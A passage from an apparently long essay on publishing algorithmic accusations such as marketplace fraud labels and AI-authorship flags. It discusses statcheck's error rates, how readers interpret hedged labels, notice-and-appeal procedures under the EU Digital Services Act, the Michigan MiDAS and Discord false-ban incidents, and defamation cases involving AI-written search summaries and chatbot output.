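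In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors*, a statement of 20 October 2016, the German Psychological Society objected that authors had no warning, no assurance that the results were correct and no chance to comment before publication. Nobody could revoke a PubPeer report after it turned out to be false, and by then it had already damaged the author's reputation.

The developers answered five days later in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink, van Assen and colleagues, 2016). They called the PubPeer postings an independent project of Hartgerink's, although Hartgerink also signed the reply. Their best argument was that they had previously written to authors privately about errors, and this had led to no documented corrections.

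In a separate letter under the same title, Hartgerink (2016) wrote that authors did get an email after a report was posted, could comment beneath it and were best placed to check it. One team had found real mistakes that way, and a member called it a "great service". Hartgerink was also rescanning the papers with a newer version of the program and would post new reports to correct false ones. The letter gave the example of a misreading that affected 151 papers, but did not mention corrected p-values, which had caused most of Schmidt's false alarms. In May 2017 Schmidt wrote that even demonstrably wrong reports remained uncorrected.

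In an interview for Tsang's *Innovator Story*, Nuijten found it odd to have to ask permission before criticising a published paper. But the society had asked only that authors have a chance to check the result and comment before the public saw it. The failure of private letters is a good reason to give authors a deadline, but not to publish without writing to them first.

### The dispute over accuracy

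A follow-up study by statcheck's developers compared the program's classifications with manual checks. Depending on the settings, statcheck flagged 85.3 to 100 percent of inconsistent results, correctly passed 96.0 to 100 percent of consistent ones, and was 96.2 to 99.9 percent accurate overall. The overall accuracy figure still appears on statcheck's website.

Schmidt used the same study's data to argue that the program performed poorly. It made 29 correct flags and 19 false ones, so only 60 percent of its flags were correct. It also missed five inconsistencies and correctly passed 632 results. These counts give an accuracy of 96.5 percent, barely above the 95.0 percent a program would have scored by flagging nothing.

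Schmidt's 60 percent is the more useful number for an author facing a public report, but it comes from an unfavourable setting. These counts imply a detection rate of 85.3 percent, the lowest in the developers' range, and under the developers' best settings the program made almost no false flags. Schmidt also counted inconsistencies in results that the program never recognised, which lowers the detection rate to about 52 percent. The lower rate matters to someone who relies on a clean report, but not to an author whom the program has wrongly flagged.

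By Schmidt's counts, the program wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of consistent results. Hartgerink's articles contained 13.5 results on average, so if the errors were independent, about a third of faultless articles of that length would get at least one false flag. In practice, the errors are concentrated among fewer authors, because someone who corrects one p-value usually corrects many. The long lists of flags make those authors' papers look especially careless.

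### What carries over to a learned model

Most of Schmidt's false alarms would have been true if worded differently. The printed p-values did not match the printed degrees of freedom, but they were not "incorrect". The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, similarly says that statcheck detects only whether a set of numbers is consistent. An operator of any system can make the same mistake by reporting what the software's finding seems to imply instead of the finding itself.

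People can't check a learned model's result the way they can check statcheck's. Anyone can repeat statcheck's calculation, and Schmidt could explain most of its false alarms in one sentence. When the developers fix a faulty rule, they can find every paper it affected. A seller who gets a score of 0.97 from a classifier can't recompute it or see which part of the listing raised it, and retraining may clear that seller and accuse another. So the operator of a learned model has less reason to publish a verdict than Hartgerink had.

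Böschen suggests that language models could handle more styles of reporting than statcheck, but could not replace a knowledgeable reader. Such a model might detect a sentence about a correction, but it might also invent one. It would be safer to have the model find the numbers and ordinary software recalculate them.

Statcheck has caused much less trouble when used privately. Since the beginning of 2017, PsychOpen (2017), a publishing platform for psychology, has run it on accepted articles and asked authors to fix any inconsistencies before publication. A false alarm then takes the author a few minutes and an email to resolve. Nuijten now also prefers to promote the program as a way to prevent errors.

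### How readers take a hedge

Softer wording may reduce harm less than operators often hope. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested the effect of wording in newspaper headlines. Phrasing a man's link to the Mafia as a question hurt readers' opinion of him about as much as stating it as fact. Even denying the link did some harm.

A later experiment, reported in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982), helps to explain why. In it, 155 students rated how outgoing a woman was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some heard only the questions an interviewer had asked her. They rated her 4.98 on average if the questions were about such things as livening up a party, and 3.77 if the questions were about feeling left out. Students who heard no tape rated her 4.40. Those who heard only the questions recognised that the questions were biased, but still drew conclusions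 from them.

Swann and colleagues argue that people assume a questioner has some reason for asking. In a second experiment, they told listeners that the questions were drawn at random from a fishbowl, and the questions alone then had no effect. The questions were about being outgoing, so the size of the effect may not transfer to accusations of wrongdoing. But shoppers who see "possible fraud?" will probably assume that the marketplace has checked its records. If the model has read only the listing, the label should include that fact.

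Adding "the seller denies this" to a label is unlikely to help much, because denials are a weak remedy. In experiments by Ruth Mayo, which Weigel (2007) describes in *Hit or Myth*, many people eventually forgot the "not" in a denial and remembered the accusation. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested innuendo about a fictional state senator in Alaska and found that a different explanation of events cleared him better than a denial did, even when good evidence supported the denial.

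An operator who describes probability in words has little control over what readers understand. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from United Nations climate reports, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, many took it to mean much less. A number is more exact, but only if readers know what it measures. The 78 percent for *Shy Girl* shows how easily they can mistake a share of the text for a probability of guilt. If the marketplace shows a number, it should be the measured precision, worded as "of every 100 sellers with this label, about 95 prove to be fraudulent".

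The label "AI-generated" has a similar problem. In experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, people trusted headlines less when they carried that label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was much smaller than that of labelling a headline false. Readers distrusted the labelled headlines partly because they assumed a machine had done all the work, so an operator who means "a chatbot helped with some of this" will convey a stronger accusation than it intends.

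### Whom the hedge protects

Even if every shopper understood that a "possible fraud" label was right 18 percent of the time, they would still buy elsewhere, and an honest seller with that label would lose the sale.

On a marketplace, hedging a label with the word "possible" mainly protects the operator. The operator can point to that word when answering complaints, and the wording may affect whether a court treats the label as fact or opinion. The seller is left with a vaguer claim to disprove. A hedge may help a novelist more than a marketplace seller, because a reader who wants a particular book can't buy the same book from someone else.

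Before launch, an operator can test whether hedging a label reduces its harm by showing volunteers invented sellers with "fraud", "possible fraud" or no label, and counting how many would buy from each. If "possible fraud" deters nearly as many buyers as "fraud", the operator should treat the two labels as nearly equally harmful when it sets the cost ratio.

### Who learns of the label, and when

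Unlike Hartgerink, the marketplace can keep sellers from ignoring its private letters because it controls their payments. It can hold payments for new orders, send the seller the exact text of the proposed label with the evidence for it, and set a deadline of perhaps seven days. If the seller doesn't answer, or a reviewer finds the answer unconvincing, the marketplace publishes the label. A fraudster who disappears after the warning loses the held payments. If someone could be physically hurt, as with a babysitter, the marketplace should suspend the profile immediately but still give notice before publishing a reason.

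The operator also has to make sure the notice arrives. Schmidt observed that the emails about PubPeer reports seemed not to reach authors who had changed employers.

A fraud warning is useful to people who are about to pay, so the marketplace can show it at checkout and tell search engines not to index it. Otherwise, a lender or future employer who searches for the seller's name may find the accusation without its date or the evidence. If the problem concerns only one listing, attaching the label to that listing also limits the harm, though the label still identifies the seller. Hartgerink's reports were about papers, and every paper had its authors' names on it.

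### One label in three versions

The marketplace could describe the same seller in any of these ways:

| Label | What it means | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraudster" | The seller deliberately cheats buyers | Proof of honest intent, which a seller can rarely supply |
| "Suspected fraud" | Somebody, or some software, suspects the seller | Proof that nobody did; even a full set of delivery receipts would not be enough |
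| "Couriers have recorded no delivery for 14 of this seller's last 40 orders" | A count from the couriers' records | Records that show a different count |

Only the last version gives the seller a specific claim to answer. A reviewer has to look up the deliveries to write it, and that check matters more than the change in wording.

A true observation can still work as an accusation, as statcheck's mismatches did. The marketplace should add how many unrecorded deliveries a typical seller has and any innocent explanation, such as that untracked post leaves no delivery record. It should also show the count for every seller, because if the count appears only beside sellers the model has flagged, shoppers will soon learn to read it as "fraudster".

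Authorship labels are harder to rewrite this way. "A detector classified 78 percent of this book's segments as AI" may be true, but it describes the detector's output, which can change between runs. Readers can check a statement such as "Three quotations in this book do not appear in the works it cites", and the author can refute it by giving the page numbers.

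## Notice, appeal, correction and withdrawal

With the stricter threshold and a reviewer on every case, the marketplace would still publish about 100 false labels among 2,475. Its staff can't tell which ones are false, but the labelled sellers usually can. The operator therefore needs a procedure for hearing them:

1. Send the seller the proposed label, with the reasons and the evidence.
2. Give the seller a simple way to answer, both before and after publication.
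3. Hide a published label while an appeal against it is open.
4. Have a person who took no part in the first decision decide the appeal.
5. Remove a false label everywhere it has spread, and tell the people who saw it.
6. Repair the cause, and look for other sellers whom it affected.

### Michigan's unanswered questionnaires

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide on its own whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS used rules rather than a learned model, and its accusations were private, but its notices failed in ways that any operator could repeat.

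MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the system could spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned 6,500 dollars in six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned 500 dollars in every week of the quarter, including the seven weeks on benefits.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often only to the person's account on the agency's website. Many people had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in. The form included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information, but no explanation of what the system had found. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. Some people first heard of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

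The agency later reviewed these cases and found that 85 percent of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong. A first review of about 22,000 of them had put the figure at 93 percent. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 percent of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. In 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle a class action.

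A marketplace's notice should include the proposed label, the orders involved, and the source of each record. The marketplace should send it by more than one route. The operator should keep every reply, since an ignored reply may become evidence of fault in a lawsuit.

The earlier advice was to publish if the seller doesn't answer within about seven days. That is fair only if a reviewer has already found enough evidence without an answer, unlike in Michigan, where the failure to answer was treated as the evidence.

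The European Media Freedom Act already requires very large platforms to give a media outlet their reasons and 24 hours to respond before they restrict its content under their own terms of service, according to the European Commission's reply to a parliamentary question. A newsroom can probably respond in that time, but someone who sells goods from home needs longer.

### Who has to prove the accusation

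A seller accused of failing to deliver 14 orders can look for postal receipts, but someone given only a score of 0.97 has no factual claim to disprove with documents. Even time-stamped drafts may not be enough to clear a writer, as the novelist Jerry Falade found.

The operator should therefore bear the burden of proof on appeal. It should have to show, with evidence other than the score, that the accusation is as probable as the publishing threshold requires. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the operator should remove the label.

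A 60 percent chance that a seller is a fraudster is far below that threshold. If the seller had to prove innocence, the label would stay up in such cases, because poor evidence also makes innocence hard to prove. The operator also holds the payment and courier records, and it chose to make the accusation.

It may still ask for documents that only the seller has, such as a supplier's invoice. But many honest sellers throw invoices away, so a missing one is weak evidence of fraud.

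Some fraudsters will escape under this rule. Operators will also lose most appeals over authorship, unless the writer admits using a chatbot or the text contains something checkable, such as an invented quotation. I don't consider these losses a defect of the rule, because an operator that can't defend a label on appeal had too little evidence to publish it.

### Wrongdoers will appeal too

If appealing is free and hides the label, every fraudster has a reason to appeal. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, make a related complaint about the 11 bodies that hear appeals against platforms in the European Union. They argue that charging users nothing, while charging platforms whether they win or lose, encourages quantity over quality. They draw on the experience of a working group of platforms, which have an obvious interest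 in lower bills, but an experiment supports their argument.

In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game. Adding an outside appeal that bound the platform made its decisions more accurate. This improvement depended on the fees. The complainant paid a noticeable sum and got it back only if they won, in which case the platform also paid for the appeal.

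A refundable deposit would discourage some fraudsters, but also honest sellers who have just lost their income to a false label or who doubt that the marketplace will admit a mistake. A marketplace can test whether it needs a deposit by working out the worst case.

If all 2,475 labelled sellers appeal, and each review counts as 0.2 of a missed fraud, as before, the reviews are as bad as 495 missed frauds. If reviewers also wrongly clear 5 percent of the 2,375 fraudsters, that adds about 119, for a total of 614. If half the harm to an honest seller happens before the label comes down, clearing that seller prevents harm equal to 9.5 missed frauds, so the appeals are worthwhile if reviewers clear at least 65 of the 100 honest sellers. That may be difficult, because the first reviewer failed to clear these same sellers. If three-quarters of the harm has already happened, even clearing all 100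 isn't enough, which is another reason to hear sellers before publishing.

An appeal can itself be evidence of innocence, which can justify hiding the label during the appeal even though about 95 in 100 labelled sellers are guilty. Suppose 60 percent of honest sellers and 10 percent of fraudsters send a reply that answers the specific orders listed. Among 100 labelled sellers, three honest sellers and 9.5 fraudsters would send such a reply on average. The probability of guilt among those who reply is then 76 percent, well below the 95 percent needed to publish.

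This argument fails if fraudsters learn to send convincing replies as often as honest sellers do. To protect buyers in that case, the marketplace can hold payments until delivery for as long as the label is hidden, so that a fraudster gains little by stalling. It can also limit each seller to one appeal per label unless there is new evidence.

### The Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes parts of this procedure compulsory. Under Article 17, any company that stores content for users must send a user a statement of reasons if it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The company must send the statement no later than when the restriction begins, and must include the facts and rule it relied on, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the decision. No statement is required for deceptive commercial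 content sent in bulk, such as spam.

Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints about such decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, which may not be decided solely by automated means. The rule still allows a model to make the first decision alone. A platform could arguably also comply by having a person approve whatever a model recommends on a complaint, so the marketplace should go further and have a new reviewer follow the same protocol as before publication.

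Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the European Commission notes that these bodies can't impose a binding settlement. An operator that wants the accuracy gain seen in the laboratory game could promise in advance to accept the body's decision.

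Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn anyone who often files manifestly unfounded complaints, then temporarily stop processing that person's complaints. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23, but a marketplace with a million sellers is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

### Whether a label alone triggers these duties

Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers four kinds of restriction: on the visibility of specific items, on payments, on the service and on the account. Its examples of restricted visibility are removing content, disabling access to it and demoting it. Adding a "suspected fraud" badge to a listing is none of these if the listing stays accessible and keeps its ranking.

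A label may still count as a restriction of visibility, for two reasons. The article covers "any restrictions" of visibility and gives its examples after the word "including", so the list is open. The reporting forms also treat labels as restrictions. The trading platform eToro (2025) published a table that counts the restrictions upheld or reversed after complaints, with a column for "Visibility restriction Labelled" beside those for removed and demoted content. A reporting form can't extend the law, but an operator would find it awkward to argue that labels fall outside a category in which platforms report them.

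A warning screen that readers must click through is a clearer case of restricted visibility because it puts an obstacle in front of the content. Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin, began accepting disputes about such screens in March 2026. A badge on a seller's profile is a less clear case than one on a listing, since the visibility rule concerns specific items and the account rule refers only to suspension and termination. An "AI-generated" label on a site that allows AI writing may fall outside Article 17 because it isn't an accusation of rule-breaking.

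The question remains open. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, includes the eligibility of decisions for review among the system's five problem areas. The marketplace may owe a statement of reasons regardless, because it holds a suspected seller's payments and Article 17 covers restrictions on payments. Sending one for every label costs little more.

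### What the appeal figures count

Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, settlement bodies overturned 52 percent of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a higher overturn rate, 74 percent, for October 2025 to September 2026, when that settlement body received 43,000 disputes.

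It would be wrong to conclude that three in four accusations are false. Many of the disputes come from people who wanted a platform to remove something, so an overturned decision often means that the platform missed wrongdoing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), on the year to March 2026, separates the two kinds of error:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after reviewing the content | Overturned |
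|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| of which, removed as fraud or scams | 33 | 58% |
| Platform left content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| of which, reported as fraud or scams | 45 | 80% |
| Platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The overall rate that year was 59 percent. Fraud and scams then became the body's largest category of eligible disputes, so the later rise to 74 percent may partly reflect a different mix of cases. The closest figure for a marketplace is the 58 percent for content removed as fraud, but it is based on only 33 decisions.

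Missing evidence distorts the figures much more. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default. It did so in 72 percent of its decisions that year. Counting these defaults as overturned would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases and in 72.1 percent of cases with a substantive legal review. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights.

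Default decisions rightly put the burden of proof on platforms, but they help users only if platforms comply with them. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, and Meta did so in about 13 percent. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the latest year and received two.

### False labels that nobody appeals

Few people appeal platforms' decisions. The European Commission's public database showed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons for one six-month period in 2026. If platforms had issued them at that rate for two years, the 165 million appeals would amount to about one for every 90 decisions. The comparison is rough, because the numbers cover different periods and many statements concern spam, but an operator should expect most of its mistakes to go uncontested.

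At the marketplace's original threshold, review left 4,275 correct labels and 1,990 false ones. If 10 percent of the wrongly labelled sellers appeal and all of them win, the operator sees 199 successful appeals. Dividing those by the total of 6,265 labels gives an apparent error rate of 3.2 percent. The system then seems to have a precision of almost 97 percent, above its 95 percent target, when its real precision is 68 percent.

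The share of appeals that succeed is no better as a measure of the labels' accuracy, because it depends on how many fraudsters also appeal. If 5 percent of them appeal and lose, about 48 percent of appeals succeed. If half of them do, about 9 percent succeed, even though the labels are the same. An operator could also reduce the number of successful appeals by hiding the appeal button.

The operator could estimate the number of false labels by multiplying successful appeals by ten only if it knew that 10 percent of innocent sellers appeal. It can find out by drawing 500 of the 6,265 labels at random and investigating each one, whether or not the seller appealed. It should find about 159 false labels, which would put precision at 68 percent, plus or minus four points. It needs this estimate to infer that about nine in ten false labels went unappealed. The audit would take about 290 hours at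 35 minutes a case.

Appeals still help to find causes, because a seller can explain a mistake that an auditor might miss. A burst of similar complaints can also expose a new fault weeks before the next audit.

### Discord's cleared accounts

From May to July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. Its software, which compares uploads with known harmful material, had matched images such as chessboards and inventory grids from the game Minecraft. One user claimed that Discord had banned them for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*.

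Discord expected false matches, so its software was supposed to pause a user's uploads while staff checked the image. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead. The company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, says the ban "just stayed in place" even after staff had cleared the account. The OECD's AI-generated summary of the incident says that the flags bypassed human review. Discord's version is more worrying for an operator, because the bans remained even though the reviewers had done their job.

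The fault had already affected about 8,200 Discord accounts before it banned about 200 more over one weekend in July. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* traces the controversy to one user's public post about grid images. Discord then apologised and said it had restored everyone, but other users attached a note to its post disputing this.

A daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have revealed the bug in May, because the count should have been zero. A marketplace needs the same check for labels. After each successful appeal, it should load the seller's public page as a shopper would and confirm that the label is gone.

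### Removing the copies and correcting the record

The label may also have reached partner sites, price-comparison services, email alerts and search results. The operator cannot withdraw screenshots, and it can withdraw other copies only if it can find them, so it should log every place it sends a label and give each label an expiry date that partners must respect. It should also record why it cleared the seller, or next month's screening may produce the same label from the same evidence.

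Removing or correcting a false accusation doesn't fully undo its effect on people who have already read it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and estimates of its size differ widely. In 2017 Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 experimental samples with 6,878 participants. After a correction, the false claim still shifted people's beliefs by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. Chan's samples came from only eight research reports, so I give more weight to the smaller figure as an average.

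Judgements of people may recover better after a correction than beliefs about events. Ullrich Ecker and Arlo Rodricks found in 2020 that a retracted allegation no longer affected participants' stated impressions of the person. But Emily Thorson found in 2016 that false claims still damaged attitudes towards political candidates even when people believed the correction. Neither study tested whether people would still buy from someone who had been falsely accused, and even a faint doubt might stop them.

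Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay or after people had seen the claim repeatedly. The marketplace should therefore issue the correction itself, quickly, and say what happened: "The courier failed to scan these parcels, and the buyers received them." A correction sent to everyone would introduce the accusation to people who had never heard it. The marketplace can use its logs to identify who viewed the label, write only to them, and let the seller decide whether there should be a public notice.

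The last step is to look for other false labels with the same cause. If one courier's faulty scanner produced a false label, the operator should recheck every label that relied on that courier's records, without waiting for the sellers to appeal. Otherwise false labels will stay up, as statcheck's false reports did.

### When to stop labelling

Labelling should stop, at the latest, when precision falls below the break-even point, which is 95 percent for the marketplace.

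To apply this limit, the operator can draw 200 displayed labels at random each month and have someone outside the labelling team investigate them without seeing the scores. Any label the investigator can't substantiate counts as false, because the operator bears the burden of proof. If more than ten of the 200 are false, the operator stops labelling.

| True precision | Chance that one monthly audit stops the labelling |
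|---|---|
| 98% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 93% | 83% |
| 90% | 99% |

The operator should set the limit in advance and let the auditor's count trigger the stop, without waiting for a manager's approval. This rule will rarely stop a good system by accident and will usually stop a bad one within two audits.

Once labelling stops, the operator should hide every label published under the same model and threshold, since on average those labels now do more harm than good. It can keep holding payments while reviewers recheck the labels, and it should restore each label only if the evidence supports it. The operator should not publish new labels until it has fixed the cause and a fresh sample of 200 proposed labels contains no more than four false ones. A system with a true precision of 95 percent would pass that test about 3 percent of the time, while one at 99 percent would pass about 95 percent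 of the time.

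## Legal exposure of the operator

Even a well-run system will accuse some honest sellers, and one of them may sue. The claim would usually be for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A court would ask whether the accusation is the operator's own statement, whether it makes a factual claim, whether anyone else read it and whether the operator was at fault. Data-protection and credit-reporting laws add other duties.

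The operator's legal exposure differs between countries and, within the United States, between states. Few courts have ruled on accusations written by AI, and most of their rulings are preliminary. The recent cases concern chatbots and search summaries, so applying them to a marketplace's fraud labels takes some inference.

### Whether the label is the operator's own statement

If a customer writes "this seller is a crook" in a review, the seller can sue the customer but usually not the marketplace. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. But the Act counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When a model labels a listing "suspected fraud", the marketplace has created that label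 if it chose the model's question, the threshold and the wording, even though the seller wrote the listing.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, an operator has a fair argument for protection if its model's label accurately repeats a customer's complaint, but not if the model adds an accusation of a crime. An operator that shows a supplier's finished label could also argue that the supplier provided the content, though this argument is weaker if the operator set the threshold or wrote the wording.

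How Section 230 applies to AI-written text is unsettled. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, so the Delaware ruling in that case does not resolve the question.

On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had complained about the answer to a search for their online shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. One version of the answer began by confirming that there were indications of scams. The summaries also listed typical tricks, advised customers what to do and linked the publishers to other companies. An affidavit said that no such link existed, and the first source cited did not mention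 the publishers.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and so had to act only after someone told it of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court disagreed. The AI summaries had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Treating the summaries like search results would also have left the publishers without a remedy, since they couldn't sue the source websites over claims those websites had never made. The court therefore denied Google the protection that the Digital Services Act gives to companies that host others' content.

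The injunction bars Google from repeating eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal and called the case one of "specific and narrow errors". No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September. Google's AI Mode had attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The court prohibited the three versions of the text that the doctor had challenged.

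A Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case on 1 June. Google's AI answers had named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes and linked to their sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court found Google itself had not used the trademarks, partly because the answers closely followed the search results and linked each statement to one. The two outcomes are compatible because trademark law and defamation law apply different tests.

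A "suspected fraud" label resembles the Munich summaries more than the Berlin ones, because no seller, customer or courier has made the accusation. A delivery count linked to the couriers' records is closer to the Berlin case, but the marketplace would still be responsible for how it selected and counted the records.

### Whether it states a fact

An operator's defense that a label is opinion is strongest when nobody could prove the label false. *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2023) shows how much the exact word matters. Both companies sell computer security software. Malwarebytes' program flagged Enigma's products as "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs", and Enigma sued for false advertising.

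Two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel held that "malicious" and "threat" could be false statements of fact, because in computer security one can check whether a program is harmful. They considered "potentially unwanted program" too subjective to prove false. The ruling revived the lawsuit but did not decide whether the labels were false.

The dissenting judge, Patrick Bumatay, thought all the terms were opinions. He warned that security companies would hesitate to flag dangerous software if a court could later disagree and make them pay. This concern is serious because computer users are harmed when a warning is missing. But a company can still warn users and reduce its legal risk by describing what the program does.

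False-advertising law is also narrower than defamation law, because it covers commercial promotion and mainly protects competitors. It could apply to a marketplace that labels other sellers and sells its own kettles in competition with theirs.

The label "suspected fraud" is legally riskier than "potentially unwanted" because shoppers will assume the marketplace has facts to support it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" does not protect a statement that implies a false fact. The label "AI-generated" also states a fact, even if that fact is hard to prove.

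An opinion can be unlawful in Germany too. LG München I treated the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, but still prohibited it because it rested mainly on the false link to other companies. The court gave the opinion less weight because it came from an algorithm and so did not express anyone's conviction. By the same reasoning, a label might get more protection if a reviewer had studied the evidence and come to believe the accusation.

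The publishers lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not think this damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The second was the claim that they sold subscriptions in a disreputable way, which appeared in neither summary. Readers might have inferred it, but German courts prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and readers could hardly avoid inferring it.

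That second point supports labels such as "Couriers have recorded no delivery for 14 of this seller's last 40 orders". But if the marketplace shows the count only beside sellers it suspects, a court could find that the label implies fraud. Many American states allow claims over true facts presented in a way that implies something false.

If neither side can prove whether a statement is true, the side with the burden of proof loses. The Munich court put that burden on Google for most of the factual claims because such claims could seriously damage a business. Google pointed to bad reviews on rating websites, but the court did not accept anonymous reviews as evidence that the claims were true. In the United States, a person who sues a media company over a statement on a matter of public concern must prove that the statement is false, under *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986).

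If a model labels a novel as AI-written, the novelist denies using a chatbot, and nobody can show otherwise, an operator in Munich would probably lose a lawsuit over the label, while one in the United States might win.

### Whether anyone else saw it

A statement that only the accused person receives is not defamatory, because defamation requires publication to someone else. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court made a similar distinction for false alerts in credit files. TransUnion, a credit bureau, used only first and last names to check customers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after TransUnion marked him as a potential match.

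Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than 60 million dollars. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court over the accuracy of their files. It compared an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

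TransUnion also argued that its alerts were not literally false, since they said only "potential match". The Court answered that the harm of being called a potential terrorist is closely related to the harm of being called a terrorist. The ruling concerned the right to sue in federal court and did not settle what counts as defamation, but it suggests that calling an accusation "possible" may not protect an operator.

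The ruling supports keeping a flag internal until a reviewer has confirmed it. Internal flags still carry some legal risk, because state courts set their own rules on who can sue, and a seller whose account the marketplace freezes may have a claim under their contract. A flag also stops being internal once the marketplace shares it with a payment company or a partner site.

Publication is harder to prove when a chatbot answers users one at a time. The complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* relies on two unnamed people who asked Starbuck about false claims, and on an answer from Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the AI's output for this figure while alleging that its output was constantly false. The Delaware judge accepted that the figure was at least possible, which was enough at that stage (Adams,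 2026).

A marketplace is unlikely to be able to argue that nobody saw a false label about a seller, because its page is public and its logs record who viewed it. The seller's lawyers could use those logs to prove how far the label had spread. The operator should still keep them, because it needs them to send corrections, and a court may penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

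An operator can also have a defence if it limits who sees the accusation. Many American states protect good-faith statements to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, but a speaker can lose that protection by telling too many people outside that group. A warning about a seller is more likely to be protected if buyers see it at checkout than if it is on a page that appears whenever someone searches for the seller's name.

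### Whether the operator was at fault

In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states have been able to let private people recover their proven losses by showing only negligence. Most marketplace sellers are private people or businesses, so cases that public figures lose for lack of actual malice are a poor guide to the sellers' chances.

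A 1985 case shows that a cheap screener's unchecked mistake can lead to large damages. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, a credit agency told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, when in fact a former employee of the contractor had. The agency had paid a 17-year-old student to read court filings, and nobody had checked the entry. A jury awarded the contractor 50,000 dollars in compensation and 300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court allowed such awards without proof of actual malice because the report concerned a private matter. A marketplace's fraud warning to every shopper might count as a matter of public concern, so the marketplace can't be sure which rule would apply.

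In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the best-known American case about a chatbot. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the answer and never published it. According to Adams, Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product could invent things. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output "would probably be false".

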